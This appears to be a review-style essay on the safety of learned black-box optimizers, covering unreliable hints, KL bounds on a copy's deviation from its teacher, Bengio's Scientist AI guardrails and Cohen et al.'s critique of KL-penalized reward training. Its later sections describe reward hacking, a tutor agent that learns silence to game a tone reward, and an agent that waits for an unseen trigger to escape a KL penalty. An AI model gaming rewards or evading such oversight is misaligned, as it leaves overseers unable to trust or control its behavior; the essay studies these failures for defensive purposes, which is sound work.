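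There is better evidence for a related failure, in which an optimizer relies too much on a flawed signal. *In-Context Black-Box Optimization with Unreliable Feedback* (Blumer, Martinelli and Kaski, 2026) studies tasks where each candidate comes with a free but possibly misleading hint, such as an expert's guess or the output of a simulator that needs little compute. The paper's model, FICBO, is a transformer trained without a teacher. Its training combines a reward, the improvement over the best value so far, with a supervised loss for predicting values. The training tasks are synthetic, with hints that range from excellent to useless, so the model has to compare hints with measured results to determine how far to rely on them.

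In one test, the goal was to find the wing shape and angle with the highest ratio of lift to drag, and the hint was the lift alone. Lift is a good guide at shallow angles, but at steep angles drag rises sharply and the ratio falls. Blumer and colleagues summed the regret over 30 trials, so the worst possible total was 30. Following the hint blindly gave 24.2, worse than random search at 12.7. The two main versions of FICBO scored 3.6 and 4.3. Within a few trials, their top candidates no longer matched the hint's top candidates.

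The team then changed the hints in the training tasks. When the hints came from only part of the objective, as in the standard training, the regret was 5.2. When they came from the complete objective, with some distortions added, the regret rose to 24.6, as bad as following the hints blindly. The model in the second case had learned to rely on hints because they were nearly always reliable in training. Both models did well on a similar task with accurate hints, so testing them on that task alone would not have revealed the problem.

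Varied training tasks reduced this failure but didn't eliminate it. When Blumer and colleagues left the added distortions out of training, the regret of one main version rose from 3.6 to 10.4. But even with varied training, the methods that relied most on hints still went to the wrong regions on a standard test function with a smooth hint that ranked the candidates wrongly across the whole search space. The training tasks hadn't covered this kind of error well.

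## Does staying close to a teacher make a learned optimizer safer?

Most tasks in this literature are harmless. An absurd learning rate, for example, wastes some computing time. But people also use black-box optimization in drug discovery and chemical design, where a trial can mean mixing real substances and a bad proposal could injure someone. Even where there is no physical danger, an optimizer can produce misleading results by exploiting an error in how its users measure success.

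The behavioral bound matters more for safety than the performance bound. If a copy rarely proposes what its teacher would rarely propose, people who trust the teacher have some reason to trust the copy.

### Why a copy might be safer

Reward training can reinforce proposals that exploit errors in the training functions. A model trained by behavior cloning could still find such an exploit by accident, but the training wouldn't reinforce it, because the loss doesn't depend on how the model's own proposals would have scored.

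The teachers are also known algorithms, with rules that people can read in the code. After its initial trials, for example, regularized evolution changes one hyperparameter of a recent good trial at a time. Nobody can find a rule like that by reading a transformer's parameters.

Because the teacher is a program, users can also check the copy against it. Before a hazardous trial, they could run the teacher many times on the same history and reject the copy's proposal if none of the teacher's proposals were close to it. This uses up some of the time the copy was supposed to save, so it makes most sense when trials are dangerous or very expensive. The check would also reject some harmless proposals, because Vizier can switch between two distant points after a tiny change in the history, and a good copy might propose one when Vizier would propose the other.

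### Prediction without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly for systems that predict instead of pursuing goals. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that would form theories about the world and estimate probabilities. It argues that dangerous agency requires intelligence, the ability to act on the world, and a preference for some outcomes over others, and that removing any of the three would prevent most ways of losing control. A model trained only to match the distribution of its data has no such preference, so by this standard a behavior-cloned transformer has none straight after training. An optimizer that can only choose numbers within fixed ranges also has little ability to act on the world.

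However, Bengio and colleagues warn that a user can turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to reach a goal, carrying out the answer, and feeding the result into the next question. OptFormer's search loop works this way, with Vizier as the agent being predicted.

They are also wary of imitation, since a model that imitates people may pick up their goals, including self-preservation. They want a model to learn whether a claim is true, not whether someone would make it. OptFormer's value predictions are closer to this ideal than its imitation of Vizier, because they concern what the function will return. The worry about hidden motives applies less to algorithms than to people, since an algorithm's objective is in its source code.

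Bengio and colleagues also describe how a Scientist AI could help to choose experiments. It would hold several theories at once, each with a probability, and rate an experiment by its information gain:

gain = H(theories) − average H(theories after seeing the result),

where H is the entropy, −Σ p log p. Suppose two theories of a chemical reaction are equally likely. Both predict that recipe A will improve the yield by 5 percentage points. Only one of them predicts that recipe B will work at all. Recipe A has an expected improvement of 5 points but an information gain of zero, because its result can't favor either theory. Recipe B settles the question, so its gain is log 2, or 0.69 nats, whatever its yield.

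To avoid computing this for every possible experiment, they would train one network to estimate the gain from simulated experiments and another to propose informative experiments more often. People would then run or simulate the proposals.

Maximizing information gain isn't safe by itself, since the most informative way to learn whether a mixture explodes may be to heat it. A system could also try to tamper with its source of information. Bengio and colleagues would exclude tampering from the scope of the experiment and use the Scientist AI as a guardrail. It would estimate the risk of harm under each plausible reading of the safety rules and block experiments above a threshold.

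*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) turns part of this plan into a formal argument. Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the predicted log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. For example, an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to 1% raises the log-odds by 2.3.

They also require "consequence-invariant" training, in which nobody rewards or selects a model for the effects of using its outputs. Behavior cloning on a fixed set of logs fits the informal version of this rule, but developers can easily break it by training ten copies and keeping the one that finds the best settings, which selects for outcomes. Choosing the copy with the lowest loss on held-out logs would avoid this.

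Their main result is that training produces a dangerous predictor with probability at most C × R, where R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of loss and C is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue that R is tiny because the harms they consider require many coordinated errors. This reasoning doesn't apply well to an optimizer, because a single bad output, such as a recipe that starts a fire, can cause harm. The paper also doesn't cover uncoordinated mistakes or the safety of agents built around the predictor, so a search loop would need its own safety argument.

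*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) calls the approach an architectural bet that a system can get better at explaining without gaining open-ended agency. *AI Safety* (2026) recommends using partly independent controls alongside the predictor's judgments. For an optimizer, one such control is a fixed limit on each setting.

### When the teacher itself takes risks

A learned optimizer that copies its teacher faithfully also copies its unsafe choices. Bayesian optimizers search for high values, and their usual acquisition functions include no separate estimate of harm. Suppose the best yield so far is 70%. One recipe is certain to give 73%, so its expected improvement is 3 points. Another has a 30% chance of giving 85% and a 70% chance of overheating and destroying the batch. Its expected improvement is 0.3 × 15 = 4.5 points, so an optimizer that maximizes expected improvement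 chooses it. The calculation counts the destroyed batch as zero improvement, the same as a harmless batch that yields 69%.

Even a teacher that doesn't look for high values can be dangerous. If 2% of a search space is dangerous, random search has an 87% chance of trying at least one dangerous point in 100 trials, and a model that imitates it perfectly has the same chance.

A model could learn little about caution from the existing logs. Klein and colleagues built BBO-Pile's 102 search spaces from machine-learning benchmarks and mathematical functions, where the worst possible result is a low score. A model trained on logs from a teacher that avoided physical hazards could learn to avoid them too, at least on similar tasks. How reliably it would do so depends on how training treats actions that never occur in the teacher's runs.

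### Acts the teacher never takes

Suppose a teacher never takes some dangerous action, and let q be the probability that its copy takes that action at least once in a run. Let K be the KL divergence from teacher to copy over a whole run. By the chain rule, K is the sum of the per-trial divergences, averaged over histories the teacher generates.

Write T for the teacher's probability of a run and C for the copy's. None of the runs that the teacher can produce contains the act, so the copy's probabilities for those runs add up to at most 1 − q. The average of a logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average, which gives

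−K = Σ T log(C / T) ≤ log Σ C ≤ log(1 − q),

where both sums cover the runs the teacher can produce. Therefore

q ≤ 1 − exp(−K).

The limit is 0.63 at 1 nat, 0.095 at 0.1 nats, and about 0.01 at 0.01 nats. K alone cannot guarantee a lower limit, because a copy can reach this one by following its teacher exactly in some runs and committing the act in the rest.

To limit the probability of the act to 0.01 in a run of 100 trials, the average divergence can be at most about 0.0001 nats per trial. A copy at that limit would still commit the act about ten times in 1,000 runs. The earlier rough estimate for the largest BBO-Pile model was 2.3 nats per run, which gives a limit of 0.90. The model's published loss therefore can't rule out dangerous behavior, though it isn't evidence of any.

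A teacher may also sometimes perform an act that never appears in its logs. BBO-Pile has 92,850 original runs by each teacher. If an act appears in none of them, its true rate on such tasks could still be as high as about one run in 31,000, at the 95% confidence level. Reading the teacher's code may show whether the act is possible.

Fixed limits on the settings give a stronger guarantee. OptFormer's program assigns zero probability to tokens outside the valid choices, so no training error can produce a temperature above the allowed maximum. This only helps if someone knows in advance which values are dangerous. Limits are harder to set when each setting is safe by itself but a certain combination is not.

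### Why a low loss on familiar tasks is not enough

K is the divergence averaged over the tasks used to measure it. If one kind of task makes up a share s of them, the divergence on that kind can be as high as K / s without changing the average. Mathematical test functions are 28 of BBO-Pile's 3,095 tasks, or 0.90%. A copy that averages 0.01 nats per run over all the tasks could therefore have a divergence of 1.11 nats on those functions, which would raise the upper limit on the probability that it does something the teacher never does from 0.01 to 0.67.

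For a kind of task that is missing from training, s is zero and there is no limit. Two models could give identical predictions on every history in the logs, but on a search space unlike any in training, one could continue to follow the teacher while the other sets every input to its maximum. Both have the same loss, so a developer can't use it to determine which one training has produced. The developer can find out by testing on new search spaces, but only for the kinds of spaces tested.

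In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) criticize the usual practice of training a model first and deploying it later, because it assumes that the situations the model meets in use won't differ much from those in training. The model's own actions can break this assumption by changing which situations come next.

### How far each method can move from the teacher

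The table compares what could happen to an act that the teacher would take with a probability of one in a million. The first two rows concern pure copying, and the other three assume perfect knowledge of the teacher's probabilities.

| Method | Largest possible increase | One in a million becomes at most | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | None | 1 in a million | The copy matches the teacher after every history |
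| Imperfect copy, K = 0.01 nats | To about 1 − exp(−K) per run | About 1 in 100 runs | K covers whole runs and holds for the tasks in use |
| Best of 100 candidates | 100 times per trial | 1 in 10,000 trials | All candidates are the copy's proposals for the current trial; any scoring rule |
| Request for an outcome that 1% of logged runs reached | 100 times per run | 1 in 10,000 runs | One request, one noise-free task, and an exact model of the labeled logs |
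| KL-penalized reward training, at 0.1 per nat | About 22,000 times per choice | About 1 in 45 choices | Rewards between 0 and 1, the best possible policy for the objective, and a penalty measured from the teacher itself |

These limits don't cover Dery and colleagues' planning methods, which submit proposals from simulated later trials, or RIBBO's requests for zero regret. Song and colleagues leave a theoretical analysis of RIBBO's regret labels to future work.

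A small error in copying the teacher can matter more than selection or a request. K, the KL divergence from the teacher to the learned optimizer, weights errors by how often the teacher takes each action, so wrongly raising an action's probability from one in a million to 1 in 100 adds only about 0.01 nats to K.

Like selection, reward training can then amplify the error. Suppose the teacher never takes a certain action, but its copy takes it once in 10,000 choices. If that action earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0, reward training with a penalty of 0.1 per nat of KL divergence from the copy would raise the action's probability to 69%.

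### When the penalty points at a copy

Language-model developers commonly penalize a model for diverging from a learned imitator of human text, because nobody can write down the exact probabilities of that text. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this penalty can fail even when the imitator is very good.

A policy can be close in KL divergence to a copy of a teacher, and the copy close to the teacher, without the policy being close to the teacher. If a teacher never commits an act and its copy commits it with probability 0.005, the divergence from teacher to copy is only 0.005 nats. A reward-trained policy that behaves exactly like the copy incurs no penalty for diverging from the copy, but its divergence from the teacher is infinite.

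Their main argument is about new situations. They consider an ideal Bayesian imitator that treats every possible program as a candidate explanation of the teacher's behavior. Each extra bit of program length halves the program's initial weight, a scheme known as Solomonoff induction. A program that fits the logs well could be altered by adding an instruction to switch to maximizing reward once some event happens. If the event never happened in the logs, both versions predicted the logs equally well, so the data can't lower the altered version's weight relative to the original's. If the instruction adds 20 bits, the altered version's weight stays at about one millionth of the original's.

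A reward-trained agent can wait for the event and then behave like the altered program. Its total penalty is about 20 bits, or 14 nats, however long it continues. In Cohen and colleagues' theorem, the limit on this penalty depends on the length of the shortest program that can describe the reward, the event and one number related to the target score, not on the amount of training data. More data leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, but they prove that this improvement is extraordinarily slow.

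For an optimizer, the event might be a search space with more hyperparameters than any in the logs, and the new behavior might be proposing a corner of that space where the surrogate overestimates the score. Both have short descriptions, but nobody has shown a learned optimizer behaving this way.

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, a language model trained to predict text. They trained an agent to play a tutor in a conversation and rewarded it for each student reply according to how positive the reply's tone was. Mixtral played the student and also served as the reference policy. The agent could diverge from that policy by up to a fixed total of 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token conversation.

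With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. The agent used most of the 20 nats at the start, because once the conversation had gone quiet, Mixtral also predicted more silence. With 10 nats, the agent only partly learned to do this. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the untrained tutor to the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and to the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

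A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of about 22,000. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a tutor who keeps responding with silence, so the agent had probably moved further from human behavior than from Mixtral. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the divergence per token was lower but silence was at least as frequent, so a developer who monitored only the divergence per token would miss the problem.

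The experiment supports the claim that reward training can amplify simple habits that an imitator hasn't ruled out. It doesn't confirm the whole theory, which concerns an ideal imitator that nobody can build. It also doesn't show that the best-scoring strategies are usually simple, because the agent's silence was simple for reasons unrelated to earning the highest reward.

Many teachers of black-box optimizers are programs that developers can still run, so developers can measure the penalty relative to the original algorithm. Language-model developers don't have this option. If the penalty is finite, the learned optimizer gives zero probability to any act the teacher never takes. The teacher's probabilities are easy to calculate for random search but may require many repeated runs for HEBO or CQR.

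### Deferring to the teacher when unsure

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda offer another remedy, in which the imitator keeps a set of models of the teacher and lets the teacher choose when they disagree. It weights the models by how well they fit the teacher's choices so far. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any of the leading models assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the teacher to choose.

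Suppose two leading models give actions A, B and C the following probabilities.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Model 2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Equal average | 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.15 |
| Cautious imitator | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |

If model 1 is correct, the teacher never chooses C. An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weights the models equally would choose C 15% of the time. The cautious imitator never chooses C by itself and queries the teacher 30% of the time.

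As long as the true teacher is among the leading models, the cautious imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the teacher does. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues use this property to fix the KL penalty. Any policy within a given divergence of the cautious imitator is also within that divergence of the teacher, so there is no mistaken probability of C for reward training to amplify.

The mathematical guarantees need a leading set large enough to include the true teacher. A model belongs to the set if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of all models ranked as high or higher. If the true teacher starts with weight w, it stays in the set throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w. The sum over time of the cubed probability of asking is at most

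A × (24/w + 12) / α³,

where A is the number of actions. Requests for help must therefore become rare eventually, but this can take very long. With ten actions, a w of 0.01 and an α of 0.0001, the true teacher stays in the set with at least 99% probability, but the bound on requests is about 2.4 × 10¹⁶.

A small simulation did far better than this. The imitator learned how a travel agent chose restaurants for three clients, considering about half a million possible models. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked the agent for help an average of 487 times per run, about 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation, and no client left. However, the true model was one of the candidates. The guarantees require this, but it can seldom be ensured in real applications.

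An algorithmic teacher makes that condition easier to meet, since it is a program. But nobody can track all possible programs, and a standard transformer doesn't track any. Developers could instead train several copies and run the original algorithm whenever the copies disagree. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues see such ensembles as a possible step, but hesitate to endorse them where mistakes could be catastrophic, because all the copies might miss the same possibility. Deferring to the original algorithm also doesn't help if that algorithm is itself dangerous. If it maximizes expected improvement, it will still choose the recipe with a 70% chance of overheating.
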